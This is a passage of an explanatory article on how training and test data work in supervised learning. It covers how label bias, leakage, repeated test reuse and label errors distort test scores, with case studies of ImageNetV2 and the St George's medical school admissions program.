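# Training data, test data and the biases that trained models inherit

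## How supervised learning uses training and test data, and what a test score measures

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a prediction rule from examples with recorded answers. Each example has features, which are the properties the rule may use, and a label, which is the answer the rule should produce. If a bank wants to predict which customers will close their accounts, the features might be age, income and card use, and the label is whether the customer left. The rule the program arrives at is called a model.

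Engineers divide the labelled data into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, on which they count its errors. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It is good at detecting models that have merely memorised their training examples, but poor at detecting faults in the labels, because both sets come from the same source. If the labels record prejudiced decisions or uneven measurement, both sets contain the same faults, and a model can score well by reproducing them.

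### Fitting and overfitting

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions are as close as possible to the labels. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from its label. For numerical labels, the usual loss is the squared difference between the two. For categories, it can be one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one.

A flexible enough model can reach zero loss without finding anything useful. A lesson from the University of Washington shows this by applying a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions, to the bank's problem of departing credit-card customers. A tree with no depth limit classified every customer correctly. When such a tree is fitted to a random 80% of the customers, it still classifies all of those correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining 20% is only about 68–72%. The lowest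 questions in a tall tree each separate a handful of customers, so they encode accidents of those few people, which is called overfitting. Limiting the depth can help. As the tree got deeper, accuracy on the held-back customers rose until it was about five questions deep and then fell, while accuracy on the training customers kept rising.

The depth cap is a hyperparameter, a setting that the analyst chooses and the fitting procedure does not change. To choose it, the analyst compares scores on cases outside the training set. If those cases also supply the final score, that score tends to be too high, because the winning setting did well on them partly by luck. Analysts therefore usually divide the data into three sets. They fit the parameters on the training set, choose between settings or rival models on the validation set, and use the test set only to score the chosen model at the end.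 Test scores become less reliable if analysts reuse the test set repeatedly, or if information about the test cases reaches the model by any route, which is called leakage.

### Ways of dividing the data

Analysts split data at random by default because the rows may be sorted. The bank file, for example, lists customers in order of their label, so a test set made from the last 20% of rows would contain mostly people who had left.

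A random split can still distribute a rare label unevenly. A stratified split keeps the share of each label about the same in every part. *Cross-validation*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with 50 cases, five of them positive. Cutting the file into three consecutive parts leaves two parts with no positives. However, stratifying makes the parts more alike than chance would, so the scores look steadier than they are.

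In a grouped split, the analyst keeps rows that belong together, such as several scans of one patient, in the same set. If some of a patient's scans were in the training set and others in the test set, a model could score well by recognising the patient. "Grouped" here does not refer to demographic groups. In a time-ordered split, the analyst fits the model to older cases and tests it on newer ones, which is how most models are used in practice.

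With a small dataset, a single split wastes data and gives an erratic score. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k parts, called folds, and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the model on it. The result is the average of the k scores. On the iris data, a classic set of 150 flowers, five-fold cross-validation in scikit-learn gives scores between 0.96 and 1.00, with a mean of 0.98. The usual advice is to use five or ten folds. An analyst who has used the folds to choose settings still needs a separate test set for the final score.

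These schemes only decide which rows go into the training data and which into the test data. They don't change the labels, so a mislabeled row stays mislabeled in either set.

### What the test error estimates

The test error is the average loss on the test set. It estimates the model's expected loss, or risk, on new cases from the same source. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, from the French computer-science laboratory LORIA, states that this estimate is guaranteed only if the test cases played no part in training, including the tuning of hyperparameters. Raschka's *Model Evaluation 2* contrasts the test error with the training error, which on average makes a model look better than it is. The test error is unbiased if the model and the test sample are independent. In practice it slightly overstates the final model's error, probably because analysts often refit that model to all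 the data, and a model trained on more data tends to do better than the one they tested.

Like any average over a sample, the test error has a sampling error. If a model gets a share e of n independent test cases wrong, the standard error is

√( e × (1 − e) / n )

For 90% accuracy on 400 test cases, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Using the normal approximation, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison teaches for tests of 30 cases or more, the true accuracy is between 87% and 93% with about 95% confidence. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. If only 40 of the 400 cases come from a minority group, the standard error of a 90% accuracy for that group is 4.7 points, so a gap of several points between it and everyone else could easily be due to chance.

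Moving cases from the training set to the test set makes the estimate of a model's performance more precise but also pessimistic, because a model trained on fewer cases fits less well. Lecture slides from LMU Munich describe this trade-off and note that the estimate varies more from one split to the next when the test set is smaller.

Everything above assumes that the training and test data come from the same source, meaning the same population, collection period and labelling process. More test cases shrink the sampling error towards zero, so the score becomes a very precise measure of how well the model predicts the labels, but not necessarily of how well it predicts what people care about.

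### How bias in the labels enters the model

Call the thing one wants to predict the target, Y. Often nobody has recorded it. What the dataset holds is a proxy label, Y′, some recorded quantity that stands in for the target, as an arrest stands in for an offence or a medical bill for an illness. Write B for the difference, so that

Y′ = Y + B

Now fit a model to Y′ by squared error. Take first all the cases that share the same features, to which the model must give the same prediction, m. Their average loss splits into two pieces:

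average of (Y′ − m)² = variance of Y′ + (mean of Y′ − m)²

The variance does not depend on m, and the second piece vanishes when m equals the mean. So the best prediction for any set of features is the average label among cases with those features, written E[Y′ | X]. Carnegie Mellon University's *Linear Regression as Prediction* (2022) gives this proof in two lines. A flexible model with plenty of data approaches that average. And since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

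E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X]

The first term on the right is the best possible prediction of the target. The second is the part of the bias that the features can predict. The model learns the second as readily as the first because the fitting procedure does not distinguish between them.

Random labelling errors do little harm by this account. If B is unrelated to the features and averages zero, E[B | X] is zero and the errors cancel, given enough data. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) distinguish label noise from label bias in the same way. Noise is generic disagreement, while bias is systematic and associated with a particular group, annotator or tool.

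Suppose next that the label bias B depends only on which of two groups a person belongs to, and that within each group it is unrelated to the features. Then E[B | X] is an average of the two groups' mean biases, weighted by the probability of belonging to each group given the features. If the features reveal the group for certain, the model learns the whole difference between those mean biases. If they carry no information about the group, every prediction shifts by the same amount and the ranking of people stays the same. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a version of this for applications rewritten to look as if a man or a woman had sent them. The predicted score changes by as much as it would under a model fitted to the true labels, plus the gap in average label bias multiplied by the change in how male a statistical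 predictor rates the application.

Testing does not protect against this bias, because the same algebra applies to the test set. When test cases are labelled with Y′, the ideal predictor of the target, E[Y | X], has a higher expected squared error than the model that learned the bias. The difference is the average of E[B | X] squared, so the better model gets the worse score.

Choosing between models on a validation set has the same problem when its labels are a proxy for the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding a feature can make predictions of the target worse, even though it generally improves predictions of the proxy. In a model that is linear in the new feature, this happens when, with the other features held fixed, the feature goes up with the proxy and down with the target, or the reverse.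 For example, suppose arrests are the proxy for offending, and the new feature is whether a person lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from that neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it took fewer to build up the record, but is more likely to be arrested again. An analyst with only arrest data can check how the neighbourhood relates to future arrests, but has to make an assumption about how the record arose to judge how it relates to offending.

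### An example with 2,000 applicants

Suppose a course has had 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, and half of each group was qualified. The selectors accepted every qualified applicant from group A, 40% of the qualified applicants from group B, and no unqualified applicants. An analyst wants a program to select applicants instead, and has these past decisions to use as labels.

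An 80/20 split with the same proportions in both parts puts 1,600 applicants in the training set and 400 in the test set. The model has two features, qualification and group, so it can distinguish four kinds of applicant. For each kind, it predicts the decision the selectors made more often in the training set. It accepts qualified applicants from group A and rejects unqualified applicants from both groups. The selectors rejected 240 of the 400 qualified group B applicants in the training set, so the model rejects all qualified applicants from group B as well, which means it rejects everyone in that group.

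The test set contains 100 applicants of each kind. The model matches the recorded decisions for all 200 As, all 100 unqualified Bs and the 60 qualified Bs whom the selectors rejected, so it scores 360 out of 400, or 90%. A rule that accepts all qualified applicants and no others differs from the recorded decisions on those 60 Bs and scores 340 out of 400, or 85%. If the answers are scored against applicants' actual qualifications instead, the rule gets 100% and the model gets 75%, because the model rejects all 100 qualified Bs.

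An analyst who has only the recorded decisions will make the wrong choice, and more data will make the analyst more confident in it. The model's five-point lead is about twice its standard error on 400 test cases, and would be more than six times its standard error on 4,000. The model also admits none of the qualified Bs, while the people it imitates admitted two in five. Amazon and St George's, a London medical school, both built real selection programs on past decisions.

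The outcome depends on the details, though. In the derivation, Y is 1 for a qualified applicant, and B is −1 for a qualified applicant who was turned down. B averages −0.6 for qualified members of group B, so a model fitted by squared error gives them a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Predicting the majority decision means using a cut-off of 0.5, so the model rejects them all. If the selectors had accepted 60% of them, the score would have been 0.6 and the model would have accepted them all.

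If the selectors behave as before but the group is removed from the data, qualification is the model's only feature. The selectors accepted 70% of qualified applicants across both groups, so the model accepts everyone qualified. This works only if every proxy is removed too, meaning any feature that carries information about the group without naming it. Suppose the data still includes a postcode that indicates the right group 90% of the time and otherwise had no bearing on the decisions. Among qualified applicants with a "B" postcode, 90% are Bs and 10% are As, so the selectors accepted 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 100% = 46%. Because this is below one half, the model rejects them all, including the As. If the postcode indicated the right group less than five times in six, the acceptance rate would be above one half and the model would accept them all.

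| Selectors accepted | Features besides qualification | Accuracy on recorded decisions | Accuracy on qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of qualified Bs | group | 90% | 75% |
| 40% of qualified Bs | postcode, right 9 times in 10 | 87% | 75% |
| 40% of qualified Bs | none | 85% | 100% |
| 60% of qualified Bs | group | 90% | 100% |

The models in the first and last rows both have a test score of 90%, even though one excludes an entire group and the other makes no mistakes about who is qualified.

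In the last row, qualified As score 1.0 and qualified Bs score 0.6, so both pass the cut-off of 0.5, but the bias can still affect who gets a place. If the course has only 100 places for these 400 people and fills them from the top of the ranking, all 100 go to group A. Whether a model passes on a bias therefore depends on how large the bias is, what the features reveal and how people use the score.

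### Kinds of data bias

The applicant example illustrates label bias, a systematic gap between label and target that differs between groups. Label bias is easy to confuse with historical bias, which Google's machine-learning course defines as data reflecting inequities that existed in the world at the time. The course's example is a file of city house prices from the 1960s, when lenders discriminated. The prices may be accurate, but houses in some districts sold for less because of that discrimination.

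Suppose instead that the selectors accept exactly the qualified applicants, but group B has had worse schools, so only 300 of its 1,000 members qualify, compared with 500 of 1,000 in group A. A model fitted to these decisions scores 100% against both the recorded decisions and actual qualification, and it accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Better labels would not change this result, because the labels are already correct. Anyone who objects to it has to object either to using qualification as the target or to the difference in schooling.

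Which of the two problems a dataset has depends partly on the question it is used to answer. The original decisions record without error whom the selectors accepted, but they become biased labels when someone uses them to mean who was qualified.

A group is under-represented when the data contain too few of its members compared with the population on which the model will work. Google's course lists several ways this can happen. A firm may survey only its own customers, a rival's customers may refuse to answer more often, or the surveyor may take the first 200 people who reply to an email. The damage can be hard to spot in an overall score. If only 100 of the 2,000 applicants had been Bs, the test set would hold 20 of them, ten of whom were qualified. A model that wrongly rejected all ten would lose 2.5 points of accuracy, and any estimate of how it treats qualified Bs would rest on ten people.

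In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced biases into seven datasets to compare the harm done by underrepresentation and by wrong labels. They altered only the training and validation sets, so the models were scored on unaltered test data. Their main measure was the gap between two groups in the share of positive cases that the model finds. For a set of chest X-rays, removing every woman from the training data raised the gap from 0.01 to 0.06. Keeping the women and switching a fifth of their positive labels to negative raised it to 0.09, and switching all of them raised it to 0.48. Across most of the datasets, removing the disadvantaged group altogether made little difference.

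Proxy features help explain where the switched labels did harm. A classifier could tell men from women almost without error from the X-rays. In the employment records, the other features were much weaker predictors of ethnicity, and switching every positive label in the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09, which could be due to chance.

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the literature overstates the problem of under-representation in training data. Their evidence is strong for data like theirs, but the result probably holds only when the features mean much the same thing in both groups, so that a model fitted to one also works for the other. It also doesn't cover the case where a group is missing from the test set, so that the test score leaves out the model's failures on that group.

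### Measures of fairness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that discrimination law or a fairness test covers. Most fairness measures compare a model's right and wrong predictions across the groups defined by such an attribute. The table shows the number of right and wrong predictions for the original 400 test applicants, with the recorded decisions as labels. "Model" is the model that uses qualification and group, and "simple rule" is the rule that accepts every qualified applicant.

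| | Accepted, label positive | Rejected, label positive | Accepted, label negative | Rejected, label negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, group A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Model, group B | 0 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Simple rule, group A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Simple rule, group B | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model marks negative. The model's rate is 0 out of 100 in group A and 40 out of 40 in group B, a difference that is not visible in the overall accuracy of 90%. So breaking a score down by group can reveal a problem even when the labels are biased.

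The false positive rate is the share of people with negative labels whom a model or rule accepts. The model has no false positives in either group. The simple rule has none in group A, but in group B it accepts 60 of the 160 people with negative labels, a rate of 37.5%. All 60 are qualified people whom the selectors turned away. The rule makes no mistakes about qualification, but on this measure it appears to favour group B.

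Scores in real audits also depend on the labels. *False Confidence* (2026) reports on a model that outlines the bones of the neck in medical images. The same predictions on 76 test images were scored twice. The average overlap score, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.89 against outlines by experts and about 0.97 against outlines by a second model, which had learned partly from the same experts' labels. The gap between age groups was smaller in the second comparison but became statistically significant, because the two models resembled each other so closely that most of the random variation disappeared.

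A model's scores, before any cut-off is applied, are calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. The fitted scores in the example are 1.0 for qualified As, 0.4 for qualified Bs and zero for everyone else. With the selectors' recorded decisions as the outcome, these scores are calibrated, since the selectors accepted 40% of the people with a score of 0.4. The version without the group feature gives all qualified applicants the same score, 0.7, and fails, because the selectors accepted all of the As with that score but only 40% of the Bs. With qualification as the outcome, both versions pass, because everyone with a score above zero is qualified and everyone with a score of zero is not. Calibration in this sense compares only people who share a score, so it does not show that the qualified Bs at 0.4 are just as qualified as the As at 1.0. *Detecting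 labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) makes the more general point that most methods for equalising predictions between groups implicitly take the training data as faithful, an assumption that fails when the data is itself the source of the bias.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups and does not use the labels. The model fails because it accepts 50% of group A and none of group B, while the simple rule passes because it accepts 50% of each. Bad labels cannot affect the measure, which makes it attractive where nobody trusts the record. But the measure also does not depend on which members of each group are accepted, so a program that took all the qualified As and all the unqualified Bs would pass too. In the scenario where worse schools left 300 qualified Bs and 500 qualified As, parity would require the course to turn away qualified As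 or admit unqualified Bs.

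## ImageNet: a test set collected a second time

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled with the objects they show. Since 2012 it has been the main benchmark for image classification. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed split and an agreed measure, which researchers use to compare their models. ImageNet is a useful first case because most of its classes are animals and things, so a wrong label is rarely unfair to anyone, and any trouble with its test scores must come from something other than prejudice.

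The usual version of ImageNet, described in CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1K*, has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The organisers of the ImageNet competition did not publish the labels of its official test set, so researchers test their models on the validation images, which they also use to choose between designs. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess matches the label. AlexNet, which revived interest in neural networks in 2012, scores about 56%, and the best models of 2018 scored about 83%. The designers of those later models had seen years of scores on the same 50,000 images, so part of the gain could have come from fitting their designs to those images.

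### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a second test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

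The researchers mixed some original ImageNet images into the grids to measure selection frequencies for old and new images under the same conditions. For each class, they then drew ten new images whose frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the originals. Finally, they checked the images by hand and removed any that were wrong. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

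Every model did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

By a more lenient measure, which counts an answer as right if the label is among the model's five best guesses, the top model fell from 96% to 90%. That put it between the competition winners of 2013 and 2014, a loss of about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line describes the relationship well:

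new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

On this line, models that scored 70% and 80% on the old images score 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, so the better model's lead grows slightly. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern, with a slope of 1.69, when they rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images in ten classes.

### Why the scores fell

Write A for a model's accuracy, S for the original test set and D for the source of images it came from. S′ and D′ are the new test set and its source. The drop in accuracy then has three parts:

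A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is ordinary sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about one point either way, far too small to explain the drop. The first bracket is what a model gains because its designers adapted it to the particular images in S. The middle bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two sources.

The newest models tended to lose slightly less accuracy than older ones. If adaptation were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues concluded that adaptation was an unlikely explanation, though they could not rule out that it had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

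The researchers thought the new images were probably harder, and showed how easily this could happen by building two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that workers had selected more often. The main new set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored 11.8 points lower on it than on the original images. With an average frequency of 0.85 the drop was 3.2 points, and with 0.93 the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the originals. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets. The choice of which correctly labelled images to include changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the full range of accuracy among the neural networks that came after AlexNet.

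The drop was puzzling because the main new set should not have been harder. Its average selection frequency was slightly above the 0.71 that the researchers measured for the original images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the way the two sets were matched. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and the errors in that estimate do not cancel out.

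Their analogy uses a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that landed heads every time, those coins will have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only half the time in later flips. The Flickr candidates resembled the fair coins because nobody had yet removed the doubtful images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a new image than for an ImageNet image.

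In a simplified model of the process, Engstrom and colleagues show that a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has ImageNet's true selection frequencies, and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. The number of workers per image is n, and α and β describe the spread of frequencies in the pool. If α and β are both 2, as in their illustration, 29% of the set matches the unfiltered pool with ten workers per image, and 9% does with 40.

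The real data matched this model's prediction. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers' answers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points. They then had 40 new workers judge each image, and measured an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they adjusted for this difference, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained.

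Their correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. The slope of the line falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer models no longer seem to lose less accuracy than older ones. But they don't lose more either, as they would if their designers had increasingly fitted them to the old images.

The new test set seems to be harder only for models. Shankar et al. (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that people were equally accurate on the old and new sets, while every model did worse on the new one. Models' rankings carry over to new data much better than their scores do. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different, and trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. ImageNet scores are thus a good guide to which of two designs is better, but they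 don't reliably predict how often a model will be right on other photographs.

### What repeated use can do

The lack of clear overfitting on ImageNet is surprising, because in theory repeated use can ruin a test set. Suppose first that an analyst fixes k models before seeing any test scores. By a standard result, there is at least a 95% chance that the test errors of all k models are within

√( ln(40k) / 2n )

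of their true errors, where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases, this margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 points for a thousand and 3.0 points for a million. Testing many models therefore costs little, provided the analyst chose them all in advance.

The guarantee fails if the analyst uses earlier scores to design later models. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that the model and the test data are then no longer independent. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and an analyst who knows nothing about them submits 1,000 sheets of coin-flip answers. Each sheet scores close to 50%. The analyst reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, then fills in a final sheet by majority vote of the 1,000. Each score contained a little information about the answers, and the vote combines it. The final sheet will therefore score about 60%, even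 though the same method would get only about half of any new questions right.

The margin for models fixed in advance does not cover the final sheet, because that sheet depends on which of the others the analyst reversed. There were 2^1000 possible combinations of reversals, and using that number for k widens the margin to about 19 points. More generally, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives the worst-case error for yes-or-no questions as proportional to √(k/n). Small test sets are therefore much easier to overfit. With 400 questions, 40 coin-flip sheets would be enough to reach 60%.

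Real analysts rarely do anything like this. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could check their progress on one set of cases, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the rankings on the two sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Several things probably limit overfitting to a reused test set. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracy alone would imply, so testing another one reveals little new. Feldman and colleagues proved that worst-case overfitting becomes milder as the number of classes grows, and ImageNet has 1,000. Researchers also tend to ignore any model that does not beat the record. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, turned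 this habit into a rule for competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so the coin-flip analyst would learn almost nothing.

### Leakage

Data preparation mistakes that leak test information have done far more demonstrable damage than overuse of test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. By May 2024 their list, on Princeton University's page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The true number is probably higher, because most of the surveyed reviews examined what papers reported and not their code.

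Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Researchers may have no separate test set, use all the data to fill in missing values or to choose features, or leave copies of the same case in both the training and test sets. They may use a feature that gives the answer away, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the other three types, the test set does not suit the claim. It may contain cases that are older than the training cases, contain cases from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases, such as borderline ones in a study of autism diagnosis.

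Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage matters. They found 12 suitable papers with public code and data, and four of them contained leakage. These were the only four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression, a much older method that gives each feature a single weight.

One of the four, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Over 95% of the values in its test data were missing. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps by running a program on the training and test data together, with each case labeled as war or peace. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the labels, which the random forest could use. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the study's filled-in training data.

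The table shows corrected results for these three papers, taken from the 2022 version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Paper | Best complex model, as reported | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
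| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected this, its best complex model was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 97.5% for a rule that repeated the previous year's outcome.

Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about their data and methods when they publish, so that others can check for each type of leakage.

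### Test questions in training text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are especially exposed to leakage. Their developers train them on text from across the web, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. A model trained on a test question may get it right from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. This is a form of the duplicate problem that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, but it is harder to detect. Outsiders can seldom search the training text, and even a developer who searches it for exact copies will miss translated or reworded questions.

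Benchmark makers can keep their questions private, or use only questions written after a model's training text was collected. They can also write new questions in the style of the old ones and compare the scores, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. Their experience suggests caution, because a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. Contamination is a more likely explanation if one model's score falls much further than the scores of others that did equally well on the old questions.

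Another option is a dynamic benchmark, to which people keep adding cases that current models get wrong. But *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress on such a benchmark can stall after a few rounds.

### Wrong labels in both sets

Even with fresh test cases and no leakage, the labels may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used a model to flag cases whose labels looked doubtful, then showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers. They counted the original label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

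By this method, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet it was 5.8%, or 2,916 images. Experts then checked a sample of ImageNet images that the model had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which suggests a total closer to 20%. Many of these labels were more incomplete than wrong, because the picture also showed something from another class.

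Random errors of this kind would lower scores without changing which model comes first. If a share r of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will score

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = r + a(1 − 2r)

As long as r is below one half, a better model still gets a higher score. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the wrong labels in ImageNet, the ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same.

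But they found that most of the errors were systematic. An annotator is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player, and a model can learn such patterns. For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most workers agreed on a different label from the original. Scoring models against the original labels of these images rewards them for reproducing the mistakes. Scored that way, a large model called NASNet came first of the 34 and a small one called ResNet-18 came last. Against the corrected labels, NASNet came 29th and ResNet-18 came first.

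The size of this reversal may partly reflect how Northcutt and colleagues chose the images. They used ResNet-50, which is similar to ResNet-18, to flag doubtful labels and suggest new ones, and this probably favoured similar models. They also could not tell whether the large models had learned the mistakes in training or acquired them through their designers' choices. None of the models had trained on these images, so they must have matched the wrong labels by following patterns that also hold elsewhere in the data, rather than by memorising them.

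A clean split between training and test data therefore reveals memorisation but not errors that both sets share. Northcutt and colleagues could find such errors because anyone can look at a photograph again and say what it shows. It is much harder to establish what the label should have been for a rejected applicant or an arrest.

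## St George's medical school and Amazon: programs built on past selection decisions

A college or an employer that wants a program to select applicants usually has only its own past decisions to use as labels. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, so those decisions are hard to check, and the obvious test of the program is whether it agrees with them. St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened its applicants from 1982 to 1986 with a program that had passed this test. Amazon tried to build a recruiting tool from old résumés in the 2010s. The St George's case is much better documented because a public body investigated it and the program was simple enough for people to see what it did.

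### How St George's built its program

St George's received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. Assessors rejected about three-quarters of them on the written form alone. Roughly 70% of the people they interviewed received an offer, so most of the selection happened before anyone met the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), he developed the program to reduce this work, and the hope was that it would also make selection more consistent.

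The Commission for Racial Equality, which investigated the school, described Franglen's method in its 1988 report. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the passage. Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match, using academic performance and everything else the selectors considered relevant. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian".

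In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants, with a reported match of 90–95% between their grades. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name could bring a penalty of 15 points, and the average penalty for women was three points. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school who later described the affair on his blog, saw the same applicant score 19 when entered as a white man and 37 when entered as a non-Caucasian woman. The difference of 18 points equals the sum of the two penalties. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator entering the details told Collier that the man would get an interview and the woman would not.

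### Whether the weights were fitted or set by hand

The Commission's account of St George's describes a programmer who observed decisions and adjusted his program. It does not support the view, common among writers, that this was an early case of machine learning. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the old admission files as training data from which the program learned which characteristics went with admission. In their later paper, however, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that the programmer put in the negative weights for women and non-Caucasians himself, whereas modern systems find such correlations automatically.

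So Franglen set the weights by hand. He may have used some statistics to choose their sizes, since he told colleagues who questioned the rules on names and birthplaces that those rules came from data on past admissions. But none of these accounts describes a statistical fitting procedure.

The program acquired its bias in much the same way a fitted model would have. Franglen compared the program's grades with the selectors' grades, changed the program and compared again, which is roughly what a fitting procedure does with a loss function. If the selectors marked women down, the grades from a program that treated women equally would keep differing from theirs until someone added a penalty for women. Unlike a fitting procedure, the person who wrote this penalty could have declined to add it.

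### Why the program passed its test

The 1979 comparison was a poor way to find the bias because the program was compared with the same selectors whose decisions Franglen had copied. If the selectors discriminated, each applicant whom both they and the program marked down because of sex or surname counted as a success.

Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program added no new bias and only reflected what was already there. That is probably mostly right, but the agreement figure can't establish it. They call the figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum reports it as the share of cases in which program and panel agreed. Even if IEEE Spectrum is right, 95% agreement would leave 100 disagreements among 2,000 applicants. The Commission estimated that up to 60 applicants a year lost an interview because of their race or sex. The program could therefore have been much harsher or much milder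 than the selectors towards the affected groups and still have agreed with the panel in 95% of cases. None of the accounts breaks the figure down by race or sex.

Sixty people are 3% of the applicants, but the school interviewed only about 500 people a year. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 40 of them would have received offers.

### An intake that looked diverse

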